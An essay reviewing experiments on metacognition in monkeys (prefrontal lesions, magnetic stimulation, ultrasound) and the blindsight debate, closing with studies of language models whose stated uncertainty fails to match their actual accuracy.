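A test of ignorance in the stronger sense would need trials on which the monkey has nothing to remember. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* describes experiments with such trials, in which monkeys tended to decline a memory test when they had been shown no picture beforehand. If silencing area 10 made monkeys accept those tests but still decline tests of pictures they had forgotten, the comparison with Socrates would be easier to defend.

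## Prefrontal lesions, magnetic stimulation and ultrasound, 2019 to 2026

One group ran the injection experiments of 2017 and 2018, using one drug and testing memory for pictures. If monkeys need parts of prefrontal cortex to judge their answers but not to produce them, other tasks and other ways of disturbing the brain should give the same result. Three later experiments tested this. Sze Chai Kwok, of East China Normal University in Shanghai, worked on two of them. Kentaro Miyamoto, who had led the injection experiments, led the third, so it is less independent of the earlier work.

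### Speed in place of a bet

In three monkeys, Kwok and colleagues removed the upper part of dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, including the outer part of area 9, a target of the 2017 injections. In three others, they removed orbitofrontal cortex, which lies on the underside of the frontal lobe and is involved in working out what a choice is worth. The lesioned monkeys took the tests an average of 22 months after surgery.

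The task tested memory for places. The monkey touched a red cross on a screen and then a blue square. After a delay, two red crosses appeared, and touching the one in the original place earned a food pellet. In one version, the delay varied from 1 to 16 seconds and the crosses were 23 centimetres apart. In the other, the delay was 1 second and the distance between the crosses varied from 5 to 23 centimetres. The monkeys averaged a little over 70% correct in each version, and neither lesion changed their accuracy significantly.

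The monkeys gave no confidence reports, so fast answers were counted as confident ones. By this measure, monkeys with dorsolateral lesions had lower metacognitive efficiency than unoperated controls, but only in the version of the task where the distance between the crosses varied. Monkeys with orbitofrontal lesions did not differ from the controls in either version.

The table gives P values for the dorsolateral group. The first two columns compare that group with the controls in the version with varying distances. The last column tests whether the lesion's effect differed between the two versions.

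| Measure | Standard test, one-tailed | Rank test, one-tailed | Difference between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-d′/d′ | 0.034 | 0.075 | 0.080 |
| Meta-d′/d′, Bayesian fit | 0.020 | 0.036 | 0.069 |
| Phi | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.206 |

One-tailed tests, which count only a fall as evidence, are defensible here because Kwok and colleagues had predicted a fall. Two-tailed tests would roughly double the p-values and put two of the three in the first column above 0.05. The rank tests gave weaker results on every measure, and they suit groups this small because they make fewer assumptions about the scores. None of the p-values in the last column is below 0.05, so the claim that the lesion affected only one version is not well supported.

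The controls' speed was not a very good guide to their accuracy either. Kwok and colleagues estimated what each monkey would score by chance by randomly re-pairing its answers and speeds 1,000 times. In the version with varying distances, four of the six controls scored below the 95th percentile of their own shuffled data. One of the lesioned monkeys reached the 83rd percentile on meta-d′/d′, higher than two of the controls. The controls beat chance as a group, but the test used shows only that speed and accuracy were related in at least one of them. Part of the problem is a shortage of data. About 167 trials per monkey remained after Kwok and colleagues discarded a fifth of the trials because the monkey had been slow to touch the blue square.

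The evidence that memory was intact was also borderline. In the same version, the difference in accuracy between the three groups had a P value of 0.061, closer to significance than any value in the table's last column. Unlike phi, metacognitive efficiency adjusts for differences in d′.

Kwok and colleagues suggest that the lesion mattered in only one version because monkeys have to monitor themselves more when the spatial difficulty keeps changing. The difference may have a simpler explanation, because longer delays made the monkeys both slower and less accurate, which alone links speed to accuracy. Suppose a monkey is right on 85% of trials after short delays and 60% after long ones, and that 70% of its answers are fast after short delays and 30% after long ones. Even if speed is unrelated to accuracy at any given delay, phi over all the trials is 0.11. A lesioned monkey could therefore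 get a respectable score without any insight. This effect would have raised phi less in the spatial version, because the distance between the crosses had no significant effect on speed.

To check whether difficulty could explain the result with varying distances, Kwok and colleagues split fast from slow answers separately at each distance. The group difference then became clearer with phi (P = 0.008) but was no longer significant with either version of meta-d′/d′ (P = 0.091 and 0.139).

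Kwok and colleagues also had data from the dorsolateral group on a rule-sorting task, with 3,000 trials per monkey, and found no loss of metacognitive efficiency on that task. The orbitofrontal group sorted so badly that its confidence could not be scored. They call the combined pattern a double dissociation, since the dorsolateral lesions impaired the confidence score for places and the orbitofrontal lesions impaired rule-sorting. The pattern does show that the orbitofrontal lesions had an effect, but because the two measures come from different tasks, it provides little evidence about whether confidence and performance can dissociate within one task.

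Neuronline's *Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Supports Introspection in Monkeys*, a summary from the Society for Neuroscience, presents response times as a way around the lack of confidence ratings from animals. One advantage of response times is that nobody has to train the monkey to bet, so it cannot have learned a rule linking certain memories to certain colours. But hard decisions tend to be slower and less accurate in any animal, whether or not it monitors itself. A lesion that changed how the monkeys reached a decision, or how impulsively they touched the screen, could weaken the link between speed and accuracy without affecting any judgement of confidence, so "introspection" seems too strong a word for what was measured.

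The same problem affects the orbitofrontal result. Kwok and colleagues cite work showing that rats needed orbitofrontal cortex to wait sensibly for an uncertain reward. If the region helps to turn confidence into a bet or a wait, a test that involves neither betting nor waiting would not reveal the damage.

### Magnetic pulses during and after a decision

*Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* (2022), by Yudian Cai, Kwok and others, did include a confidence report. Two monkeys, Uranus and Neptune, saw two pictures. One monkey had to press the sharper picture and the other had to press the blurrier one. How long they then waited for water was the measure of their confidence.

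On each trial, a coil against the monkey's head gave a single magnetic pulse, which briefly disturbs the neurons beneath it. The researchers targeted the upper part of area 46 on the right side, which lies in the region that the 2019 lesions removed. The pulse came 100 milliseconds after either the pictures appeared or the monkey chose. On half of the 20 days, the researchers turned the coil 90 degrees so that it made the same noise and vibration without stimulating the target.

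The early pulse lowered metacognitive efficiency in both monkeys (P = 0.002 in Neptune and 0.013 in Uranus), and the late pulse had no significant effect in either. On days with the turned coil, each extra second of waiting was associated with 16% higher odds of being right in Neptune and 19% higher odds in Uranus. With the early pulse, the increase was practically zero in both.

The monkeys waited about as long on average as before, so the pulse had not simply made them more cautious. But their waiting times no longer differed between right and wrong answers, which indicates a loss of metacognitive sensitivity. The extra escapes after pulvinar silencing were not enough to establish such a loss.

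There is also good evidence that the monkeys' waits depended on their own answers, not just on how hard the pictures looked. When two pictures differ clearly, a wrong answer usually means that the monkey got unusually poor evidence on that trial, so its confidence should be low. Without effective stimulation, the monkeys waited longer on easier pairs when they were right and gave up sooner on easier pairs when they were wrong. A monkey judging only by how the pictures looked would have waited longer on easier pairs whether it was right or wrong. With the early pulse, the pattern was not significant in either monkey.

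Accuracy did not change, but this is only limited evidence that the pulse spared perception. The computer kept adjusting the difficulty to the monkey's recent answers, which would hold accuracy roughly constant even if the monkey saw less well. A monkey with impaired perception would instead need easier pictures. Cai and colleagues found no significant difference in picture difficulty with and without the early pulse, though the difference was close to significant in Uranus (P = 0.074). Accuracy also depended on difficulty in much the same way with and without the pulse.

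The experiment included no stimulation of other brain areas for comparison, because the monkeys' head implants left little room. A pulse elsewhere on the frontal lobe might have had the same effect. But distraction alone would not easily explain why the pulse spared accuracy, or why an identical pulse a moment later had no effect.

These monkeys were also used to test whether response time can stand in for confidence. Before the stimulation experiment, Uranus, Neptune and two others had done the picture task and a memory task with no pulses. Quick answers were somewhat more likely to be right in both tasks, but the monkeys did not wait any longer after giving them, so they apparently made no use of their speed when they bet. Miyamoto's monkeys had behaved similarly in 2017.

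With the early pulse, Uranus and Neptune started to wait longer after quick answers (r = −0.195 between response time and wait). Cai and colleagues suggest that the monkeys could no longer judge their answers directly and relied on their own speed instead. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* repeats this interpretation. The correlation accounts for only about 4% of the variation in waiting, so it is modest evidence for a change of strategy. But if the interpretation is right, it is a problem for the 2019 study, which measured confidence by response speed, a cue that healthy monkeys seem to ignore.

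The magnetic stimulation experiment is much more convincing than the other experiment from Kwok's laboratory, even though it used only two animals. It also extends the dissociation from memory to perception.

### Choosing between skill and luck

In Miyamoto's third experiment, monkeys had to judge their chances of being correct before they answered. Miyamoto, D'Ambrogio and colleagues (2026), in *Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition*, trained four macaques to choose between two patches of moving dots and then report whether the dots in the chosen patch were moving left or right.

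The white patch was the skill option. A correct answer always earned juice, but between 3% and 75% of the dots moved together, so the task ranged from nearly impossible to easy. The blue patch was the chance option. All its dots moved together and the monkeys rarely got it wrong, but a correct answer earned juice with a probability of 10% to 90%, shown by the number of dots. A monkey that expects to be right on 75% of trials with a particular white patch should choose it over a blue patch with a 60% chance of juice, but not over one with a 90% chance.

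During this first choice, the dots in both patches moved downwards. After the monkey chose, the motion turned unpredictably 90 degrees to the left or right. The monkey could therefore see how hard the task would be but not work out the answer in advance.

Over 48 sessions, the monkeys chose the skill option more often when they were more likely to succeed at it, and less often when the chance option was better. They gave less weight to their own likely success than to the odds of the chance option, whereas people doing a similar task weighed the two about equally. In one of the four animals, likely success had no positive effect on average, but it had a positive effect in all four when the analysis was limited to the easier white patches, in which at least a quarter of the dots moved together.

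The monkeys' choices might not involve self-assessment. After thousands of trials, they could have learned to treat strong motion as a sign of juice, like a large number of blue dots. Miyamoto and colleagues address this by comparing trials with equally difficult white patches. The monkeys judged the motion more accurately when the chance option they had turned down was good than when it was poor (P = 0.013). This suggests that they gave up a good option on the particular trials when they were more likely to judge the motion correctly. Another possibility is that they tried harder after giving up a good option. The improvement was not larger in sessions when they did this more often, which counts against a general willingness to make an effort, but not against extra effort on single trials.

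Brain scans showed that, during the first choice, activity in two areas on the lower side of prefrontal cortex varied with the monkey's chances of success. Activity in area 45a varied with likely success on the skill option, and activity in area 47/12o with the odds of the chance option. The researchers then disrupted each area with ultrasound, focused through the skull for less than a minute on each side before the task. Three monkeys did 80 sessions in total, divided between area 45a, area 47/12o, a control site elsewhere in the brain and a sham treatment. Each monkey had five to seven sessions of each kind.

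After ultrasound to area 45a, the monkeys became less inclined to choose the skill option as their chances of success improved, the reverse of the usual effect. Ultrasound to area 47/12o instead weakened the influence of the chance option's odds on their choices. Each effect differed significantly between the two sites (P < 0.001 for both), a double dissociation between the monkeys' forecasts of their own success and their forecasts of chance outcomes. Neither treatment detectably changed how well the monkeys then judged the motion (d′ compared across both treatments and the control sessions, P = 0.70).

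The reversal is the most striking result, and it differs somewhat from what a loss of self-assessment would produce. The table shows how often a hypothetical monkey might choose the skill option over a chance option with middling odds.

| | Hard motion | Easy motion |
|---|---|---|
| Before ultrasound | 40% | 70% |
| No idea of its own chances | 55% | 55% |
| Equally reluctant about all skill options | 20% | 46% |
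| Effect of likely success reversed | 40% | 30% |

A monkey can avoid easy motion more than hard motion only if it can still tell them apart. If it had lost all sense of its chances, it would treat the two alike. A monkey that had only come to like the skill option less in general would choose it less often but still prefer the easy version.

Miyamoto and colleagues think that the monkeys lost a reliable estimate of their own success and therefore began to avoid the skill option. The monkeys had never had much of a preference about the hard patches, so the avoidance appeared only with the easy ones. This may be right, and the damage to their choices was clearest on the easier trials. But the explanation requires an aversion as well as a lost estimate, and an aversion alone could explain much of the result. Pulvinar silencing raised a similar problem, since monkeys may turn an option down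 for reasons other than doubt.

In trials with two blue patches, where skill hardly mattered, the monkeys compared the odds less well after ultrasound to area 47/12o than in control sessions (P = 0.029). The change after ultrasound to area 45a was not significant (P = 0.076), but the two sites did not differ significantly (P = 0.64). Area 45a may therefore also contribute to comparing ordinary odds, in which case the disruption there was not specific to the monkeys' judgement of themselves. Miyamoto and colleagues acknowledge that this also limits their findings.

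*Identification and disruption of a neural mechanism for accumulating prospective metacognitive information* (Miyamoto, Trudel and colleagues, 2021) had linked such forecasts in humans to the anterior lateral prefrontal cortex, a region without a close match in macaques. Magnetic stimulation of that region made people worse at choosing which task to attempt but not at the task itself. The 2026 study found that the region's connections with brain areas involved in the task resemble those of areas 45a and 47/12o combined.

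### Before and after the answer

When a monkey forecasts its success before answering, it can go by how hard the task looks, how it has done on similar trials and perhaps how alert it is. When it bets after answering, it may also have access to the evidence behind that particular answer. The 2026 study was designed to withhold this evidence by turning the dots only after the first choice.

The magnetic experiment suggests that the evidence from the decision matters for later confidence. A pulse while the monkey was deciding impaired its later bet, which it placed by waiting for several seconds, but a pulse at the start of the wait did not. Confidence may therefore form at the same time as the choice. The Transmitter's *Is confidence a second thought—or part of the first one?* (2026) describes the same possibility, that neural circuits sometimes calculate the two simultaneously. However, a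 single late pulse is a weak test of whether confidence forms after the choice, because the pulse is brief and the monkey has several seconds to reconsider. The 2017 injections can't show when confidence forms, since the drug was active throughout the trial.

The two kinds of judgement also involved different brain areas. Disturbing the upper part of prefrontal cortex affected judgements made after an answer, while forecasts depended on areas lower down. Miyamoto and colleagues think the two kinds may differ in nature, and that judgements about past decisions are sometimes closely tied to the process that made those decisions. But the experiments also used different tasks, animals and methods, and none had the same monkeys forecast their success and then bet on the result.

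The difference in timing also makes the spared performance less surprising in the 2026 study. In the 2017 study, the monkey's answer and its bet concerned the same memory, so a failure of one without the other needed explaining. In the 2026 study, the monkey chose a task before seeing which way the dots moved, so there is little reason to expect that disrupting this choice would also impair its later judgment of direction. The unchanged d′ is therefore weaker evidence for a separate system that monitors performance.

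## What the dissociations show about the mind

In the most convincing prefrontal experiments, a monkey's answers stayed about as accurate as before while its bets on them got worse. Researchers usually infer that answering and judging the answer are separate processes, and that the intervention disturbed only the judging.

This pattern is a single dissociation, and it is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than it seems, because betting well may be harder than answering. Similarly, a chest infection may leave a person able to walk as well as ever but unable to run, even though both activities use the same lungs.

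A double dissociation would rule out the possibility that one ability is just more fragile than the other. It would require one intervention that impairs the bets and spares the answers, and another that does the reverse. The monkey experiments haven't produced this result. The double dissociations from the injections and the ultrasound were between one kind of judgement and another, not between bets and answers.

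An intervention that impairs only the answers may be very hard to find, since ruining the evidence behind an answer would normally ruin the bet too. In *Blind Insight*, Scott, Dienes and colleagues (2014) report a possible exception in people. They had data from 450 volunteers who judged whether items followed a set of rules and rated their confidence in each judgement. The researchers used some of each person's answers to identify those performing at chance, then analysed those people's remaining answers. These answers were no better than guesses, yet people were still more confident, on average, when they were right than when they were wrong.

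Someone who is right half the time overall, but more than half the time when confident, must be right less than half the time when unsure. Their confidence must therefore draw on information that their answers did not use, or did not use properly.

### A criterion left over from better sight

In *A detection theoretic explanation of blindsight suggests a link between conscious perception and metacognition*, Ko and Lau (2012) tried to explain blindsight without positing two visual systems. They began with four features of patients' behaviour: patients are unusually reluctant to say that a target is there, they have little confidence in their forced choices, their confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right, and their sensitivity in detection is lower than their forced-choice scores predict. They proposed that all four arise because the brain fails to keep track of how its visual signals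 have changed.

Suppose empty trials produce evidence with an average of 0 and targets an average of 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. The best criterion is 2, halfway between the averages. Damage then lowers the average for targets to 1.8, so the best criterion is now 0.9, but the brain keeps using 2.

| | Before damage | After, old criterion | After, new criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in forced choice | 99.8% | 90% | 90% |
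| Hits in yes-no | 98% | 42% | 82% |
| False alarms in yes-no | 2% | 2% | 18% |

With the old criterion, the observer reports no target for most of the targets it can locate. Low confidence arises the same way. If the observer feels confident only when the evidence at the place it chose is above 2, it will be confident in about 43% of its forced choices, though 90% are correct.

The old criterion doesn't explain the loss of sensitivity, however, because d′ in the middle column is still 1.8 in both tasks. Ko and Lau's explanation also requires the criterion to vary from trial to trial. If it varies with a standard deviation of 1, the effect on the yes-no task is the same as adding noise to the evidence, and the measured d′ falls from 1.8 to about 1.3. Forced choice is unaffected because the observer only compares two places.

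This account partly fits the monkeys. Cowey and Stoerig's animals could locate lights that they classified as blanks, which is what an old criterion would produce. The lower yes-no sensitivity in T and A is consistent with an unsteady criterion. But T and A were biased towards "yes". In the worked example, an observer with the old criterion says yes only when the evidence favours a target by about seven to one, whereas these monkeys looked even when it favoured an empty screen by two to one.

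The monkeys also adjusted their criterion well to the frequency of targets, and Yoshida and Isa reported correlations stronger than −0.82 in every condition. Because the monkeys received juice when they were right, feedback that a patient doesn't get in daily life, their criterion may have started too high and come down with practice. That would reconcile the results with the account, but would leave only the unsteadiness to explain the monkeys' behaviour.

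Ko and Lau think that keeping track of one's signals probably depends on prefrontal cortex, and that V1 damage may produce blindsight partly by affecting prefrontal cortex from a distance. The prefrontal experiments in monkeys don't support this account, because the monkeys' bets must have failed for some reason other than a criterion that no longer fit the signal. An injection into area 9 spared recognition, so the memory signal was apparently as strong as before, and a criterion learned before the injection should still have been right.

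### One signal, read twice

The bets could fail because of noise. Take a display whose evidence, x, has an average of 1 in favour of category A and a standard deviation of 1. The monkey answers from x itself but bets from a copy of x, which picks up some extra noise, n, on the way:

answer A if x > 0, and B if x < 0

bet high if x + n favours the chosen answer by more than 1

The table shows what happens as the standard deviation of the extra noise increases.

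| Extra noise in the copy | None | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| High bets when right | 59% | 58% | 55% |
| High bets when wrong | 14% | 33% | 41% |
| All high bets | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Phi | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

Degrading the copy of the evidence used for the bet cannot change accuracy, because the answer never uses that copy. The monkey bets high about as often as before, so it hasn't become cautious, but its bets have lost most of their connection with whether it is right. The model therefore produces a dissociation between performance and metacognitive sensitivity without a separate process for judging the answer. The answer and the bet rely on the same evidence, but the bet receives a more degraded version of it.

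Phillips lists several explanations that Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau have considered for why healthy people's confidence tracks their accuracy imperfectly. The evidence may decay after the decision, it may pick up noise, or the criterion for confidence may vary more than the criterion for the answer. They also mention a separate, unconscious stream of processing, but the other three explanations don't require one.

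A noisy copy of the evidence could account for the effects of the 2017 injections on the memory task. The double dissociation would then mean that evidence about earlier pictures and evidence about the last picture influence the bet through different routes. A noisy copy could also explain why, after the early magnetic pulse, the monkeys waited as long as before overall, but their waiting times no longer tracked whether their answers were right.

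A noisy copy of the evidence can't explain every dissociation. Noise can weaken the relation between a monkey's chance of being correct and its choices, but ultrasound to area 45a reversed that relation, which noise can't do. The copy also can't be informative when the evidence behind the answers is useless. If Scott and colleagues are right about their volunteers, people sometimes have a source of confidence that this model leaves out, though the monkey results don't yet require one.

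### Changing confidence without touching the brain

Suitable stimuli can also change a healthy animal's confidence without changing its accuracy. When the evidence had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the model monkey with the escape bar was right on 84% of trials when it had to answer, and escaped on 24% when it could. If a second stimulus doubles both the mean and the standard deviation, the monkey is still right on 84% of trials but escapes on only 12%, so it appears half as doubtful.

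Odegaard, Grimaldi and colleagues (2018), in *Superior colliculus neuronal ensemble activity signals optimal rather than subjective confidence*, use such a difference to separate optimal confidence, which follows the real chance of being right, from subjective confidence, which the animal shows in its behaviour and which may be mistaken. In most experiments the two rise and fall together, so a neuron that seems to signal confidence may only be signalling how good the evidence is.

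The researchers recorded from the superior colliculus, which lies below the cortex and takes part in decisions, while monkeys judged moving dots and could sometimes opt out. With ordinary stimuli, a computer program could predict a monkey's correct choices from the neurons' activity. Starting about 230 milliseconds after the dots appeared, it predicted them better on trials where the monkey had declined to opt out than on trials without that option. Earlier studies had treated this kind of difference as a signal of confidence.

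Odegaard and colleagues then used pairs of stimuli that gave the same d′ but different rates of opting out. The program now did about equally well with both, so the colliculus as a whole seemed to follow accuracy rather than the monkeys' reported confidence. But the program could have missed a small difference, and Grimaldi, Cho and colleagues (2018) did find a few individual neurons there with a distinct confidence signal.

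The result is a reason to interpret the pulvinar recordings cautiously. Monkeys are less accurate as well as less confident when they judge ambiguous displays, so the activity of those neurons may also have varied with accuracy. Silencing the neurons was a better test of their role in confidence.

Healthy rats can even produce something that looks like blindsight. Osako, Sakurai and Hirokawa (2018), in *Subjective decision threshold for accurate visual detection performance in rats*, trained three rats to go to the side where a light had flashed, or to stay at a central port if there had been no light. The rats missed about 20% of the brightest lights and about 80% of the dimmest. On half the trials, a shutter closed the central port half a second after the flash, so rats that had stayed there had to pick a side. They picked the correct side more often than chance, though two of the three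 did no better than chance with the dimmest light.

These rats had no brain damage, and Osako and colleagues attribute the result mainly to a conservative criterion. In monkeys, the evidence for an effect beyond a conservative criterion is the loss of sensitivity that Yoshida and Isa measured.

### Cautious sight or no sight

Phillips thinks that in human patients, much as in the rats, a single conscious signal underlies both correct guesses and denials of seeing anything. G.Y.'s criterion was about two standard deviations towards "no" in a yes-no task but neutral in forced choice.

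If this is right, patients should report more when the question changes, and sometimes they do. In a 2001 experiment, Petra Stoerig and a colleague flashed a bright white stimulus at many places in G.Y.'s blind half. G.Y. hardly ever pressed a key when told to press it on seeing something, but pressed it across large parts of the same area when told to press it on being aware of something. Another patient, S.L., first classified each trial as seen or guessed, and later used a four-step scale. Some of the "guesses" turned out to include weak experiences, and S.L. showed no sign of performing better than chance when choosing "no experience".

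In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, Michel and Lau reply that S.L. was at chance in four of the five tasks and still reported awareness more than half the time. They accept that patients may often know that something happened. But a vague impression that something happened carries no information about which of two things it was, so it can't explain how patients discriminate between them. I think this is the best point in their reply, because it applies even if Phillips is right that the patients are never wholly unaware.

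They also rely on an experiment that made G.Y. equally accurate in both halves of the visual field by using weaker stimuli in the good half. G.Y. reported awareness on 43% of trials in the good half and 3% in the blind half. Phillips answers that equal scores don't imply equal experiences. A colour-blind driver can tell from the position of a traffic light that it means stop, as well as anyone else can, but doesn't see what they see. A person might well apply different criteria when reporting two experiences that differ this much.

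G.Y. also placed bets in that experiment, and his bets matched his accuracy less closely in the blind half of his visual field. Phillips suggests that fear of losing money could distort such bets. Michel and Lau point out that G.Y. bet high equally often in both halves, which is hard to explain if he was more cautious in the blind half.

The deeper disagreement is over what a criterion is. Phillips takes it to be a standard for responding, and thinks the patient experiences signals that fall below it. Michel and Lau think there may also be a perceptual criterion, which a signal has to pass to be experienced at all. They note that the neurons that respond to elephants fire occasionally in everyone, but people don't have faint experiences of elephants when this happens. They also cite illusions that shift the measured criterion and seem to change what people perceive, not just how they answer.

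Phillips objects that this adds a second criterion when one is enough. In *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis* (2021), he argues that researchers should assume perception is conscious until the evidence forces them to abandon that assumption. Michel and Lau reasonably ask what evidence could ever force this if every criterion shift is treated as a mere change in reporting habits. They also concede that researchers cannot tell from hits and false alarms alone which kind of criterion has shifted.

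The dispute bears on the monkeys because their sensitivity differed between yes-no and forced-choice tasks. G.Y. showed the same gap for stationary stimuli, and Phillips attributes it to a criterion that shifted between trials, citing evidence that G.Y.'s answers depended on earlier trials. A similar analysis of T and A would be useful. Phillips's argument is about people, but anyone who extends it to these monkeys could explain their gap only by a shifting criterion, since the monkeys were not cautious.

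Even a clear answer wouldn't settle whether the monkeys saw the spots. Michel and Lau think a patient's criterion shifts because the patient has no experience to keep it steady, so an unsteady criterion would be consistent with the monkeys either seeing the spots or not seeing them.

### How much to conclude

Researchers draw at least four conclusions from these experiments, and each claims more than the one before:

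1. The report uses some information, or some step, that the answer does not need.
2. A particular brain region is necessary for that step.
3. The animal represents its own state, for example that it remembers something or is probably right.
4. The animal is aware of the stimulus, or is not.

There is good evidence that confidence reports depend on a step beyond those needed to produce the answer. After the memory injections and the early magnetic pulse, the reports tracked accuracy much less closely, while accuracy itself was largely unchanged. The extra step could be just a noisy copy of the evidence, so this conclusion doesn't require a faculty of introspection.

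Miyamoto and colleagues go further and assign the step to particular regions. Their case is fairly strong for areas 9 and 6, because silencing either area spared the bets that silencing the other impaired. The magnetic stimulation had no comparison site, and reluctance to act on one side could also explain the pulvinar result. Any claim that a region is necessary must also allow for the possibility that other areas had taken over some of its functions by the time of the test. V1 damage can't support such a claim about reports, because it weakens the signal that both reports and answers depend on. Ko and Lau's link to prefrontal cortex rests partly on brain imaging, including low activity in G.Y.'s left prefrontal cortex, but Phillips replies that this could reflect a lack of later thought about the stimulus rather than a lack of experience.

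The real disagreement between the prefrontal researchers and their critics is about whether monkeys represent their own states. The critics think a bet is a learned act that the monkey performs because it has been rewarded. Yoshida and Isa describe their own yes-no task in these terms, and Osako and colleagues note that reward can often explain why animals decline difficult stimuli. The waiting times of Cai and Kwok's monkeys are evidence against the simplest version of this view, in which the monkeys follow a rule that easy pictures are rewarded. But the model with the noisy copy would produce the same pattern of waiting by using a quantity about the dots twice, without representing "I am probably right".

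The monkeys' bets could still express confidence even though they learned to bet for juice. Children also learn when to say "I'm not sure", partly from how adults react. Whether the bets express confidence depends on which cue controls them. If a monkey that had learned to bet on its memory also bet sensibly in an unfamiliar perceptual task from the first few trials, a rule about familiar pictures could not explain it. The injection experiments don't provide this evidence, because they recorded bets only in the task in which the monkeys had learned to place them.

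Claims about awareness need a further premise that connects reports with experience. Cowey and Stoerig supplied it by analogy with patients. Lau supplies it with a theory, summarized in Closer to Truth's *Lau's Perceptual Reality Monitoring Theory*. On this theory, conscious seeing requires the brain to represent its own visual representation, and in blindsight only the visual representation is present. *HMeta-d*, a paper on measuring metacognition, calls it plausible that lost insight and lost visual experience have this common cause. By contrast, Osako and colleagues infer from a steady criterion that visual awareness is present in rats.

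*Deflating inflation* objects that Ko and Lau assume, without argument, that criteria and confidence ratings measure visual experience. G.Y.'s results give this objection some support. In the matched experiment, he bet high equally often in the blind and good halves of his visual field, but reported awareness on only 3% of trials in the blind half. Since willingness to bet didn't match reported awareness in a subject who can speak, it would be risky to treat a monkey's bets as a substitute for reports of awareness.

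The opposite error is also possible, because people can adjust their behaviour after a mistake without reporting that they made one, as *Metacognition: computation, biology and function* describes. In *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, Pennartz, Farisco and Evers (2019) therefore treat metacognition as part of one of six indicators, which also include goal-directed behaviour and susceptibility to illusions. They would combine the six into a graded score, a little like the scale doctors use for coma, rather than relying on any single indicator.

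By that standard, the V1 experiments are weak evidence that monkeys can lose awareness of a light and still locate it. The prefrontal experiments provide almost no evidence about awareness, because the monkeys recognized pictures and judged motion as well as before, and nothing they did suggests that they had stopped seeing the pictures.

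## Language models that answer correctly but say they do not know, 2022 to 2026

The monkeys with V1 damage could point to a light and then respond as if there had been none. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can show a similar mismatch. A model may give a disclaimer, stating that it doesn't know or can't tell the answer to a question, yet answer correctly when it has to.

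Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, measured this mismatch with trivia questions. They asked each model a question and, in a separate conversation, asked whether it knew the answer. The model therefore couldn't base its report on an answer it had just given. The table shows three commercial models from late 2025 and a much smaller open one. (The last two columns follow from the other figures that Park and colleagues give.)

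| | Correct answers | Correct on disclaimed questions | Claimed to know, when right | Claimed to know, when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 54% | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 77% | 97% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 82% | 84% | 53% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54% | 52% | 17% | 12% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered 82% of the questions it disclaimed and 93% of all the questions. If it had disclaimed questions at random, both figures would have been about 93%, so its disclaimers carried some information. GPT 5.2 was right on far fewer of its disclaimed questions, but its type 2 d′ was almost the same (0.94, compared with 0.95 for Claude). The two models differed mainly in how readily they disclaimed questions, and GPT 5.2 disclaimed very few.

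Llama 3.2 3B comes closer to a dissociation. It answered more than half the questions correctly but claimed to know the answers to only 15% of them, and it made that claim hardly more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

In an earlier and more encouraging study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues found that models could predict fairly well which questions they would get right, and that larger models did better. Steyvers and Peters (2025) describe one of the study's methods in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. The experimenter asks the model whether its own answer is true and records the probability it gives to "true" rather than "false". The models in the study are long out of date, but researchers still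 use the method.

Steyvers and Peters report that the probabilities a model assigns to its answers usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than its stated confidence does. A model that says it does not know can therefore be leaving out information it has about whether its answer is right.

### Luck, caution and wording

Some right answers after a disclaimer are lucky guesses. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models true-or-false logic puzzles, and the models answered about 79% correctly. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it on 34.5% of the puzzles, although every puzzle had a definite answer. When the researchers removed the option again, the models correctly answered about 66% of the puzzles they had marked "Unknown".

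Guessing alone would give 50% accuracy. By the simple correction for guessing, the models knew the answer to about 32% of these puzzles, and slightly more than half of their correct answers were lucky guesses.

Ling and colleagues conclude that the models were biased towards "Unknown" rather than unable to answer. When asked to explain these choices, the models attributed at least 94.6% of them to the puzzle being unanswerable rather than to their own inability. But in a logic puzzle, "Unknown" means that the given statements don't settle the conclusion, and failing to find a proof is some evidence that there isn't one. Once the "Unknown" option is removed, the model can infer that the conclusion must be either true or false, much as a monkey in a forced-choice task can infer that there is a light somewhere. Many of the "Unknown" choices may therefore have been wrong answers about the logic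 rather than reports that the model didn't know.

This would also explain why the extra option had little effect on ordinary multiple-choice questions. It less easily explains why the words "Triangular" and "Cerulean" worked almost as well as "Unknown". One model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty, so the models seem to have inferred the likely purpose of a third option.

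Caution matters more in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026). They gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 1,000 four-option questions. It answered 63.7% correctly when it had to choose. When it could decline, it answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and declined the other 56.6%. If its accuracy on the questions it answered in the second test was the same in both tests, it had been right in the first on about 60% of the questions it later declined.

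Kumaran and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o was more likely to answer than to decline only when its confidence was above about 77%. They encouraged this caution by telling the model that it was better to be safe than sorry and that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

Yet caution can't fully explain the result, because GPT-4o didn't decline the right questions. In the forced-choice test, its probabilities ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one about 90% of the time. Assuming the evidence followed bell curves, GPT-4o would have been right on roughly 94% of the questions it answered if it had declined those with the lowest probabilities. It was right on 69%. The extra option may have caused part of the shortfall by changing some of its answers. But GPT-4o also seems to have used the available information poorly when deciding whether to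 decline, like a monkey betting from a noisy copy of the evidence.

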